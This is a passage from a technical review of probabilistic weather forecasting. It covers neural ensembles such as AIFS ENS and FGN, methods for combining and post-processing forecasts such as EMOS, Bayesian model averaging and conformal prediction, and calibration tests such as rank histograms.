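ECMWF (2025) put the 51-member AIFS ENS into service alongside the physical ensemble on 1 July 2025. Over a year of test forecasts, Lang and Magnusson found improvements of up to 25% for variables above the surface, and ECMWF reports a typical reduction of 5–15% in medium-range errors. The physical ensemble was still better for wind at 10 metres and for some variables around the 100 hPa level, near the base of the stratosphere.

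The spread is less satisfactory than the scores. Outside the tropics, it was larger than the error of the ensemble mean for several variables, most visibly the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, for which spread and error matched less closely than in the physical ensemble. Lang and colleagues suggest that the starting perturbations are responsible. ECMWF sized the singular vectors for its physical ensemble, and the neural forecasts, which have smaller errors, probably need smaller ones. Early tests with a different size improved the calibration.

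The current version has run since 12 May 2026 and produces 51 members four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*. It replaces the almost fair CRPS with a loss that scores the forecast at several spatial scales, so the loss also depends on how neighbouring locations vary together. Version 1 had to limit the fine detail carried from one step to the next, because small-scale noise otherwise built up and made pressure contours wiggly. Version 2 does not need this limit because of the new loss.

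### FGN

FGN (functional generative network) combines a generator with a deep ensemble. Its developers trained four networks from different random starts, and each produces 14 of the 56 ensemble members. Each member uses the same network throughout its forecast but receives 32 new random numbers at every step. These numbers adjust the network's internal layers in the same way everywhere on the globe, which amounts to a small random change in its parameters.

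FGN also learns from scores at single locations, yet it reproduces much of the dependence between locations. Alet and colleagues' intuition is that this happens because only 32 numbers produce the variation in about 87 million output values. The network cannot vary each location independently, so the easiest way to score well everywhere may be to learn how the locations vary together. Some humidity forecasts show a honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, possibly because the same restriction makes nearby values move together too closely.

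In forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's in 99.9% of cases, by 6.5% on average. For regional averages, which depend on the links between locations, the improvement was 8.7%. FGN's ratio of ensemble spread to ensemble-mean error was close to 1 at all lead times for the variables shown, while GenCast's was slightly worse over the first five to seven days. The comparison between FGN and the physical ensemble is mostly indirect, through GenCast's lead over that ensemble.

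It is hard to tell how much using four networks helps, because the full system also uses larger networks and shorter steps. A single smaller FGN network with GenCast's 12-hour step was already 4% better than GenCast, and the three changes together added 2.5 percentage points. Four networks also give a poor estimate of model uncertainty in any one forecast, because a variance calculated from four independent Gaussian draws has a standard error of 82% of the true variance. The networks have the same design, data and objective, so they can also share a bias.

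Training the networks separately lets developers replace a faulty one without retraining the others, a practical benefit that scores do not measure. During development, one network produced unstable forecasts, so the developers discarded it and trained a replacement from a new random start.

### Forecasts for weeks ahead and for cyclones

In December 2026 ECMWF began experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead with a version of AIFS ENS that uses 24-hour steps. A six-week forecast then needs 42 steps instead of 168, so errors have fewer opportunities to build up. The grid is coarser, at about 1°, and the model includes more of the stratosphere, where sudden warmings can affect the weather below for weeks.

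ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that this model matches the probabilistic skill of the physical ensemble from week two to week six, with much smaller systematic biases. The smaller biases are a limited advantage, because forecasters at this range routinely subtract a model's average error. Lang and colleagues found in 2024 that AIFS-CRPS's advantage at longer lead times mostly disappeared after such a correction. AIFS-SUBS has a clearer advantage in forecasting the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical storms that travels eastwards over several weeks. Its forecasts of the oscillation's cloud signal remain useful for about eight days longer than the physical model's.

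Events such as sudden warmings are too rare for one test year to be informative, so ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for verification. It also notes that 17 days before the warming of 10 November 2026, 45 members predicted it. The forecast was impressive, but one event is not enough to judge whether its probability was right.

For tropical cyclones, FGN's average track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. Part of that gain came from its six-hour time step, which makes storms easier to follow. Alet and colleagues also described an experimental extension that predicts a cyclone's position, strength and size directly.

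DeepMind published a cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry found that its track forecasts for the season to 6 September were better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, by up to 30% at five days, and that its forecasts of storm strength were about as good. The official forecast is a single track, so this comparison tests the centre of the model's distribution but not its spread.

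### One outcome for each date

The ERA5 record that ECMWF used for AIFS-CRPS contains more than 55,000 six-hourly states between 1979 and 2017. No two are alike, so the record provides only one outcome for each starting state. A generator learns a distribution by treating some states as similar and pooling the outcomes that followed them.

Proper scores reward the correct distribution given everything the network can distinguish. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of morning, and the afternoon temperature error has a standard deviation of 1 degree after one kind and 3 degrees after the other. The network then scores best by issuing the same mixture, with a standard deviation of 2.2 degrees, on both. Its probabilities will be correct on average but wrong every day. A physical model could distinguish the two if its equations contained the process that makes them different.

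The single outcome also mixes two sources of uncertainty: errors in the starting analysis and the randomness of the next six hours. AIFS-CRPS trains from one unperturbed analysis, so the network has to produce enough spread to cover both. If each contributes a variance of 1, the network learns to add noise with a variance of 2. Starting its members from perturbed states then counts the analysis error again and raises the total to 3, which makes the spread 22% too large. Lang and colleagues mention this overlap as a reason to include perturbed states in training. The overlap may contribute to the excess spread of AIFS ENS, alongside the size of the singular vectors.

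*DEF* (Millard, Carr and colleagues, 2025) separates the two sources by design. It trains a diffusion model to produce alternative starting states for an existing deterministic network. The user sets the strength of these perturbations with a single number, so the ensemble's initial spread is again an input. The tests used a very coarse grid of 5.625°.

A generator trained on an analysis also learns the peculiarities of the system that produced it. ECMWF's upgrade of its analysis in May 2026 would therefore have made the older AIFS models less accurate. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature at 2 metres rose by up to 20% when version 1 started from the new analysis. Additional training on a few months of data from the new system removed the problem, except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

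### The growth of tiny errors

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones, because processes such as thunderstorms amplify them within hours. This limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Suppose today's errors double in 1.5 days, and the doubling time halves each time the error does. Repeatedly halving the starting error then extends the forecast by 1.5 days, then 0.75, then 0.375 and so on, for a total of no more than 3 days. If errors of every size doubled in 1.5 days, each halving would add another 1.5 days, without limit.

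Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather, an early deterministic network. Starting errors similar in size and structure to today's grew roughly as in a physical model, but much smaller errors lacked the rapid initial growth. Anyone relying on the network would therefore wrongly conclude that ever better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. A plausible reason is that the training data contain no two dates with almost identical weather, so the network had no direct examples of what a tiny difference does.

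Generators add random noise, so two runs from exactly the same state diverge at the first step. This limits their forecasts even with perfect starting data. The size of the noise comes from training on today's imperfect analyses, so the limit partly reflects the quality of those analyses. If observations improved greatly, a generator would still add the same amount of noise until its developers retrained it.

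The published scores of GenCast, AIFS ENS and FGN do not show whether these models reproduce the true growth of tiny errors, because a model can have the correct spread at today's error levels and still behave wrongly at much smaller ones. Pangu-Weather would also have passed a test at today's levels. Researchers could test this directly by starting two runs from slightly different states with the same sequence of random numbers, then comparing the growth of their difference with that in a high-resolution physical model. They could also start runs from identical states with different random numbers, and check whether the differences spread from small scales to large ones at a realistic rate.

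### Thousands of members

Once a network is trained, each extra member takes so little compute that ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* mentions the prospect of much larger ensembles. Larger ensembles are most useful for rare events. A 50-member ensemble would usually miss an event with a probability of one in a thousand. The 7,424 members in *Huge Ensembles Part II* would contain about seven examples on average, and the estimated probability would have a standard error of 37% of its value.

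That ensemble used 29 separately trained deterministic networks instead of a generator, with 256 perturbed starting states for each network. According to the paper, it contains events four standard deviations from the ensemble mean. If members were Gaussian, an ensemble of that size would include such a value at about 37% of locations, compared with 0.3% for a 50-member ensemble. The larger ensemble gives users better probabilities and complete examples of how an extreme event could develop. Millard and colleagues object that large collections of deterministic networks have no probabilistic formulation and tend to have too little spread.

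Adding members cannot correct errors in the ensemble's distribution, and these errors matter most in the tail. If the true distribution is Gaussian, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations is 0.135%. If the ensemble is also Gaussian, with the correct mean but a standard deviation 10% too small, its estimate of that chance converges to 0.043% as members are added, less than a third of the correct value.

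A coarse grid can also limit how well an ensemble forecasts extreme rain. In April 2025 Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. ECMWF's physical ensemble and its neural one, AIFS ENS, both gave early warning of an extreme event but underestimated the highest totals. AIFS ENS underestimated them more, and Lang and Magnusson consider its coarser grid a likely factor. Running thousands of members on the same grid would not correct an error caused by the grid. Neural models do not always underestimate extremes, however. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS came closer than the physical ensemble to the temperatures of a heatwave in France.

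Checking the tail of a forecast distribution requires many cases. At one location, a one-in-a-thousand event occurs about once in three years of daily forecasts, so researchers have to pool locations. Alet and colleagues did this for values above the 99.99th percentile of the local climate. They calculated how much a user would save by using each forecast to decide on precautions. By this measure, FGN matched GenCast for temperature and was better for wind speed. The test compares how well the two ensembles warn of locally extreme weather, but because each had only 56 members, it shows little about the very small probabilities that only thousands of members can resolve.

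## Combining forecasts and correcting them against past errors

To get a single predictive distribution from a set of ensemble members or models, forecasters merge the separate forecasts, adjust them using past forecasts and outcomes, or do both. Merging requires choosing between two natural ways to average distributions.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Suppose one model forecasts a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 1, and another a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. A forecaster can average the probabilities that they give to values up to $x$, or average their quantiles at each level $\tau$:

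$$F_P(x)=\tfrac12F_1(x)+\tfrac12F_2(x), \qquad F_Q^{-1}(\tau)=\tfrac12F_1^{-1}(\tau)+\tfrac12F_2^{-1}(\tau).$$

Suppose two equally weighted Gaussian forecasts have means of −1 and 1, and each has a variance of 1. Averaging their probabilities, also known as linear pooling, produces a mixture. As in a deep ensemble, its variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, which is $1+1=2$. Averaging their quantiles produces a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, because the shifts of −1 and 1 cancel at every level. The mixture has a 95% interval of ±2.65 and a 1.1% chance of a value above 3, compared with ±1.96 and 0.13% for the Gaussian.

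Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles rest on different assumptions about why models disagree. Averaging probabilities treats each model as a possible account of the future and keeps the disagreement. Averaging quantiles treats each model as a noisy estimate of one true distribution, so the disagreement is sampling error that should cancel. For example, averaging probabilities is better if two epidemic models differ because one assumes that schools will close, while averaging quantiles is better if they differ because they estimated the same growth rate from different small samples.

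The format of the forecasts also limits how they can be combined. If every model supplies paths, a forecaster can average probabilities by pooling all the paths, which preserves the dependence between steps. Quantile averaging works on one step at a time and produces no paths. However, many epidemic forecasters submit only quantiles, which makes probabilities hard to average, according to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*.

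### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging the probabilities of calibrated but different forecasts gives a forecast that is too spread out, or overdispersed. Let $Z_i=F_i(y)$ be the probability that forecast $i$ assigned to values up to the outcome $y$. For a calibrated continuous forecast, $Z_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The combined forecast's value is the weighted average of the $Z_i$. Because the forecasts differ, the $Z_i$ are not perfectly correlated, and their average has a variance below 1/12. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the combined distribution too often.

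For example, let the outcome be $A+B+\varepsilon$, where all three terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows $A$ and issues a Gaussian forecast with mean $A$ and variance 2. Another knows $B$ and issues one with mean $B$ and variance 2.

| Forecast | Average forecast variance | Variance of the actual error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 2 | 2 | 90% |
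| Average of quantiles | 2 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.5 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Someone who knows both $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Both averages reduce the error, but neither narrows the distribution to match. The result in the last row is much better than either, but it requires adding $A$ and $B$ instead of averaging them.

Gneiting and Ranjan study a remedy, the beta-transformed pool, which passes the averaged probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The forecaster estimates the beta distribution's two parameters from past cases. The probability stays the same if both parameters equal 1, but if both equal 2, a probability $F$ becomes $3F^2-2F^3$. Then 50% stays at 50% but 5% shrinks to 0.7%, which narrows the forecast distribution. The method remains less common than the plain average, according to *Combining predictive distributions for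 time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

The forecasts that go into an average are usually too narrow, so the extra width from averaging often helps. Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as a reason the plain average works well.

### Evidence from epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting hubs, which collect predictions from many teams in a common format, have tested these methods repeatedly. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of weekly US influenza admissions from 42 models over two seasons. The weighted interval score in the table adds up penalties like those in the Winkler score over several intervals, and lower scores are better.

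| Forecast | Weighted interval score | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 34.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 46% | 78% |
| Best single model | 31.9 | 40% | 85% |
| Simple baseline | 47.1 | 50% | 78% |

Averaging probabilities scored best of the three combinations. Its 95% intervals contained almost exactly 95% of the observed values, but its 50% intervals were too wide. The result depends partly on the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually early and large peak that many models missed. In calmer periods, the quantile methods did better. Three single models beat every combination, but forecasters could not have known beforehand which ones would.

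The median of quantiles takes the middle model's value at each quantile level, so one extreme model cannot move it far. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether weighting models by their recent scores improves on it. They used three influenza seasons and calculated the weights from the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives the scores of national forecasts relative to the unweighted median, so values below 1 are better.

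| Weighted combination | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one weighted version beat the unweighted median, but no version did so in all three. The six-week median beat it in the first two seasons and did worse in the third. The weighted means failed badly in the first season. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be the best choice, because a forecaster has to pick a method before the season starts.

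Combining models does not remove errors they share. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, the median combination gave intervals for case numbers that were well calibrated one week ahead but increasingly overconfident at longer horizons. Its 95% intervals for deaths had the right coverage at all horizons up to four weeks. Deaths follow infections with a delay, so much of the information needed to predict them is already in the data, but case numbers can change direction for reasons that none of the models accounted for.

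### Gaussian regression on an ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) learns from past errors how to correct both the centre and the spread of an ensemble. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced it for members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ with variance $S^2$. The corrected forecast is

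$$y \sim N\left(a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_Mx_M,\; c+dS^2\right).$$

When the members are exchangeable, they all receive the same weight and the forecast mean simplifies to $a+b\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean. The coefficient $a$ removes a constant bias, $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and $d$ scales the ensemble variance. With $a=0.5$, $b=1$, $c=1.5$ and $d=0.8$, an ensemble mean of 12 °C and a variance of 1 give a Gaussian with mean 12.5 and variance 2.3. If the ensemble variance is 4, the forecast variance rises to 4.7.

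Forecasters fit the coefficients by numerically minimising the average CRPS over recent forecasts, using the Gaussian formula from the first section. A proper score measures the centre and the spread together, so fitting to it is safer than tuning the spread to one diagnostic that may mislead. Gneiting and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, which minimises the logarithmic score. For temperature, intervals that should have covered 66.7% of outcomes covered 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with the CRPS, and the CRPS intervals were 8% narrower. Maximum likelihood probably gave wider intervals because the logarithmic score penalises a few large errors so heavily that the fit widens every forecast.

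The data came from the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble whose standard deviation Gneiting and Raftery had to multiply by 1.62. EMOS reduced the CRPS for sea-level pressure by 16% compared with correcting the members only for bias. Accuracy improved as the training record grew to about 30 days and declined slowly beyond 45 days, probably because the model's biases change with the seasons.

In about 28% of the pressure forecasts, the EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the five ensemble members, although both had the same nominal coverage. EMOS also made little use of the ensemble spread for pressure. The estimate of $d$ was close to zero on most days, so the forecast width came almost entirely from past errors. This was partly because three members were nearly identical. When Gneiting and colleagues prevented negative weights, which dropped two of these three members, $d$ was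 mostly above zero.

### The return of a parametric assumption

The members of a physical ensemble can have any distribution, but EMOS replaces them with a Gaussian. When it is uncertain whether a cold front will reach a city by noon, the members may split into a cold group and a warm group. EMOS then gives too much probability to the temperatures in between, as the single Gaussian does for the factory that either runs or stays closed.

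The appropriate family of distributions depends on the variable. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) lists a Gaussian for temperature and pressure, a Gaussian cut off at zero for wind speed, and either a truncated logistic or a generalised extreme value distribution for rainfall. The probabilities of extreme events then depend on the tail of the chosen distribution, as they do in a purely parametric forecast.

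Assuming a shape for the distribution also helps when the ensemble is small. Counting the members of a five-member ensemble can produce only the probabilities 0, 20%, 40% and so on, and it assigns zero probability to values outside the members' range. A curve fitted using errors from many earlier days can give probabilities between these steps and outside that range.

### Bayesian model averaging

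Bayesian model averaging corrects an ensemble without merging its members into a single peak. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, place a small distribution around each member and add these up:

$$p(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}w_k\,N\left(y;\;a_k+b_kx_k,\;\sigma^2\right).$$

The weight $w_k$ is the estimated probability that member $k$ is the best one. Past data don't show which member was best in each case, so the fitting algorithm alternates between two calculations. First, it uses the current weights and $\sigma$ to calculate the probability that each member was best in each past case. For example, if two equally weighted members forecast 10 and 13, the outcome was 11 and $\sigma=1$, the probability that the first member was best is 82%. The algorithm then averages each member's probabilities over all cases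 to get its new weight, re-estimates $\sigma$, and repeats both calculations until the values settle. Raftery and colleagues then adjust $\sigma$ to minimise the CRPS.

The variance of the result is the variance between the corrected members plus $\sigma^2$. A raw ensemble includes only the first term, which is why its spread can be larger on days with larger errors and still be too small on average. In one forecast for Packwood, Washington, two members predicted about 11 °C and three about 18 °C, and the observed temperature fell outside their range. Over six months, the members' range contained 29% of observed temperatures, whereas a calibrated five-member ensemble would have contained 67%.

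In the example of the cold front, this method would keep both peaks, but it still assumes a Gaussian around each member. If the members are exchangeable, none is better than another in the long run, so forecasters weight them equally. Schefzik and colleagues report that EMOS and Bayesian model averaging generally perform about equally well, which suggests that clearly separated peaks rarely make much difference to the average score.

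### Restoring the dependence between times and places

EMOS and Bayesian model averaging usually correct each variable, place and time separately, which loses the dependence between them. Schefzik and colleagues give an example with five weather variables on a 500 × 500 grid, at ten heights and 72 lead times. That makes 900 million quantities, far too many to fit a model of how they all vary together.

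Ensemble copula coupling takes the dependence from the raw ensemble instead:

1. Correct the distribution of each quantity separately.
2. Take as many values from each corrected distribution as there are members, for example at evenly spaced quantiles.
3. Give the lowest value to the member that was lowest in the raw ensemble, the second lowest to the member that was second lowest, and so on.

In an example with three ensemble members, the corrected values are 9, 12 and 15 °C for Monday and 8, 12 and 16 °C for Tuesday.

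| Member | Raw Monday | Raw Tuesday | Corrected Monday | Corrected Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Member B was warmest on both days and remains so. If the software joined the corrected values at random, the coldest value for Monday might be paired with the warmest for Tuesday. The reordering takes almost no computation and leaves the distribution for each day unchanged.

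The method assumes that the raw ensemble represents dependence correctly. This is plausible for physical models because their equations link neighbouring places and times. But a small ensemble also contains chance correlations, and the reordering copies those too. If a neural network produces only separate quantiles, there is no raw ensemble to copy, and the forecaster must model the dependence another way, as Choi and colleagues did with a Gaussian copula.

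### Conformal prediction

EMOS intervals are right only if the assumed family is. Conformal prediction needs no such family. Besher and colleagues class it as distribution-free calibration, which a user can add to any existing forecaster. The standard version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the forecasting model on one part of the data.
2. Forecast $n$ further cases and record the absolute errors.
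3. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error, where $k=(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new case with point forecast $\hat y$, issue the interval $\hat y\pm q$.

With 99 recorded errors and a 90% target, $q$ is the 90th smallest. If the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. In general,

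$$P(y\in[\hat y-q,\,\hat y+q])\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

This holds for any sample size, error distribution or model, although a poor model produces wide intervals. The sample size limits which coverage levels are available, since a 95% interval requires at least 19 recorded errors.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, not to calm and volatile periods separately. A common refinement takes a model's lower and upper quantiles, $l$ and $u$, and computes $\max(l-y,\;y-u)$ for each outcome $y$. This is the distance by which $y fell outside the interval, or a negative number if it fell inside. Moving both bounds outward by the appropriate quantile of these values keeps intervals wider where the model predicts more uncertainty.

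In a time series, the new case is the latest, and its error tends to resemble recent errors more than old ones. The cases are therefore not exchangeable, and the proof does not apply. The effect on coverage can be small if the series is stable and the record is long, because the recorded errors then include calm and volatile periods in the right proportions. But if all the recorded errors come from a calm period with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the standard deviation then rises to 1.32, the nominal 90% interval for Gaussian errors is ±0.82 and covers only 47% of new outcomes.

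Adaptive versions react to such changes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one in 2021 that adjusts the target miss rate after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Because $\alpha_t$ stays within fixed limits, the hits and misses must balance in the long run. With these settings, the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from 10% by no more than $91/T$ percentage points multiplied by 100, which is 9.1 points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, without exchangeability.

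Long-run coverage is a weak requirement, though. A forecaster could reach 90% with intervals that are infinite on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth. The correction also comes after the misses. In the example above, $\alpha_t$ would need about 30 steps to approach zero, and the intervals would then alternate between the largest calm-period error and infinite width. Developers can reduce this problem by replacing old errors with recent ones. The correction is slower still for forecasts several steps ahead, because each outcome arrives later.

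### A large test three to five weeks ahead

Past errors are especially useful for correcting forecasts several weeks ahead, because a model's small errors have time to build up into systematic ones. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Microsoft Research called probabilistic bias correction. It divides the local climate for the time of year into five equally likely ranges and corrects the forecast probability of falling below each boundary, without assuming a family of distributions.

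The method corrects the forecast in two ways and averages the results. The first correction subtracts the average past error at the same place and season. If a model has given the driest fifth a 35% probability on average, but only 20% of outcomes fell there, a new forecast of 50% becomes 35%. The second correction uses a regression for each place to combine the model's probability with the climate average and two recent observations. The past cases include hindcasts, which are forecasts for earlier years made with a current model.

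Guan and colleagues scored weekly averages for days 19–25 and 26–32. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that always gives each of the five ranges a 20% probability, and 1 for a perfect forecast. Over 2016–2024, they compared the method with ECMWF's physical ensemble with its standard bias correction applied. Skill for temperature rose by 26–37% from 0.07–0.10, and skill for pressure rose by 16–32% from 0.06–0.11. For precipitation, the standard correction left almost no skill, while the new method scored roughly three times the uncorrected ensemble's 0.023. Despite these large relative gains, the corrected forecasts were only modestly better than the climate average.

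The method also doubled the average skill of ECMWF's neural model AIFS-SUBS in 2025, from 0.03, and improved an ensemble that another neural network had already corrected.

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a live competition, provided a stricter test because nobody could adjust a method to outcomes that had not happened yet. It collected weekly forecasts from 34 teams. In autumn 2025 the Microsoft entry, which used corrected versions of two ensembles, came first for all three variables at both lead times. It also beat a combination of six weather centres' models. One season has only 13 weekly forecasts for each lead time, but the entry significantly outperformed ECMWF's bias-corrected ensemble over 26 weeks in autumn and winter.

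Some of the improvement comes from information that the ensemble did not use. For the physical ensemble, the regression with recent observations contributed more than subtracting past errors. The improvement in score after correction therefore does not measure how wrong the original spread was.

Five ranges also give little information about extremes, so Guan and colleagues trained a separate version on ranges of 5% each. Across 88 severe floods, the uncorrected ensemble's skill in forecasting extreme rain was 0.04–0.07, and this version improved it by 86–150%. The standard correction left this skill unchanged or reduced it, so correcting a model's average behaviour can remove useful warnings of rare events.

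## Tests of whether an ensemble matches the true uncertainty

The usual standard for judging an ensemble's own spread, before any correction, is exchangeability between the members and the truth. Suppose someone hides the true temperature among the 50 values from an ensemble and shuffles all 51. If nobody can pick out the truth more often than one time in 51, on any kind of day, the ensemble meets the standard. Formally, the joint distribution of the truth $Y$ and the members $X_1,\dots,X_n$ stays the same when any of them are swapped. The definition also applies to whole paths or weather maps.

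Ideally, the ensemble members and the actual weather would come from the same distribution on every date. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that a single outcome cannot show whether they do. Even an outcome outside the range of all 50 members proves little, since this should happen on average on 2 dates out of 51 even for an ideal ensemble. Forecasters therefore have to pool many dates, but errors on different dates can then cancel.

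### The rank histogram

A rank histogram uses only the order of the values. For each date, the forecaster sorts the $n$ members and finds the position of the outcome among them, from 1 (below every member) to $n+1$ (above every member). If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, each position has probability $1/(n+1)$, so the histogram over many dates is flat apart from chance variation.

A U-shaped rank histogram means that outcomes fall near or beyond the extreme members too often, which forecasters usually interpret as too little spread. A dome suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests bias. In a large sample, if a Gaussian ensemble has half the correct standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 26% of outcomes instead of 10%. With twice the correct standard deviation, they each contain 0.5%.

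Small samples are harder to interpret because each rank holds few outcomes, only about two for a hundred forecasts from a 50-member ensemble. Forecasters can merge ranks or apply a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from equal. The standard test assumes independent dates, so it can reject a good ensemble when the weather persists from one day to the next. Imprecise instruments add an error to the measured outcome that the members lack, which produces a U shape even if the ensemble is perfect. Adding random noise of the same size to each member before ranking removes this effect.

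In 2001 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill showed that wrong forecasts can produce a flat histogram. His example combines forecasts that are biased high, forecasts that are biased low, and forecasts with too much spread. In the version below, the outcome always comes from a standard Gaussian, and a very large ensemble has each fault on a third of the dates.

| Ensemble | Outcomes in lowest tenth of ranks | Middle 80% | Highest tenth |
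|---|---|---|---|
| Centred 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Centred 0.5 too low | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Standard deviation of 1.3 | 4.8% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| All dates together | 10.1% | 79.8% | 10.1% |

The forecast is wrong on every date, yet the combined histogram is almost exactly flat. Separate histograms would reveal the faults only if the forecaster grouped the dates by something that distinguishes the different kinds of forecast, such as the season or the ensemble mean.

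### Spread and error

Another common test compares the spread with the error of the ensemble mean. If the truth and the members are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the truth differs from the centre of that distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average of $n$ members differs from it with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Adding the two gives

$$\text{expected squared error of the mean} = \frac{n+1}{n}\times\text{average ensemble variance},$$

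where the ensemble variance uses the divisor $n-1$. For a perfect ensemble of 10 members, the squared error should therefore be 10% larger than the squared spread, and for 50 members 2% larger. Without the factor, a small ensemble would look overconfident even if its members came from the right distribution.

Forecasters make a similar allowance for observation error. Suppose ten members have an average variance of 4, so the expected squared error against the truth is 4.4. If the thermometer's own error has a variance of 1, the expected squared error against its readings is 5.4. Forecasters subtract the 1 before making the comparison. In forecasts for the next few hours, the ensemble variance may be no larger than the observation error variance, and the result of the test then depends heavily on how well they know the instrument's error variance.

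A constant bias adds its square to the mean squared error, which can look like too little spread. One version of the test, the Reliability Budget, also subtracts this square. Hamill's mixture would nearly pass either version because its opposite biases average to zero, and its average ensemble variance of 1.23 is close to its mean squared error of 1.17.

Equality over all dates also doesn't show that the spread is larger when errors are larger. In the earlier example, the series alternates between calm periods with a standard deviation of 0.5 and volatile ones with 1.32. An ensemble could have a spread of 1.32 in the calm periods and 0.5 in the volatile ones and still have the correct average variance. Grouping the forecasts by spread would reveal this, because those with a spread of 1.32 would have a typical error of only 0.5.

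### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram tests the probabilities an ensemble gives to one event, such as a temperature above 35 °C. The forecaster groups dates by the forecast probability of the event (10%, 20% and so on) and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

On a reliability diagram, small ensembles fall off the diagonal even when their members are exchangeable with the truth. Suppose an event has a 20% chance every day and ten members are drawn from the correct distribution. By chance, no member shows the event on about 11% of days, and five members show it on about 3% of days. The event still occurs 20% of the time in both groups, so the forecast probabilities of 0% and 50% both look wrong. A larger ensemble reduces this effect.

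### How errors cancel

Dirkson and Buehner identify faults that comparing spread with error can miss. They describe each member by its long-run mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ over all dates, and the truth by $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$. For example, the long-run variance of temperature measures how much a member's temperature varies over a whole summer, and is usually much larger than the ensemble variance on one day. The members and the truth are exchangeable only if they have equal means and equal variances, and the covariance between two members equals the covariance between a member and the truth.

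Variation that the members share does not contribute to their disagreement, so the average ensemble variance is $\sigma_x^2-\text{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$. For a very large ensemble, the expected squared error of the mean is

$$\sigma_y^2+\text{Cov}(X_i,X_j)-2\,\text{Cov}(X_i,Y)+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2.$$

Subtracting this error from the ensemble variance gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{spread}^2-\text{error}^2] = -(\Delta\mu)^2+\Delta\sigma^2-2\,\Delta\Sigma.$$

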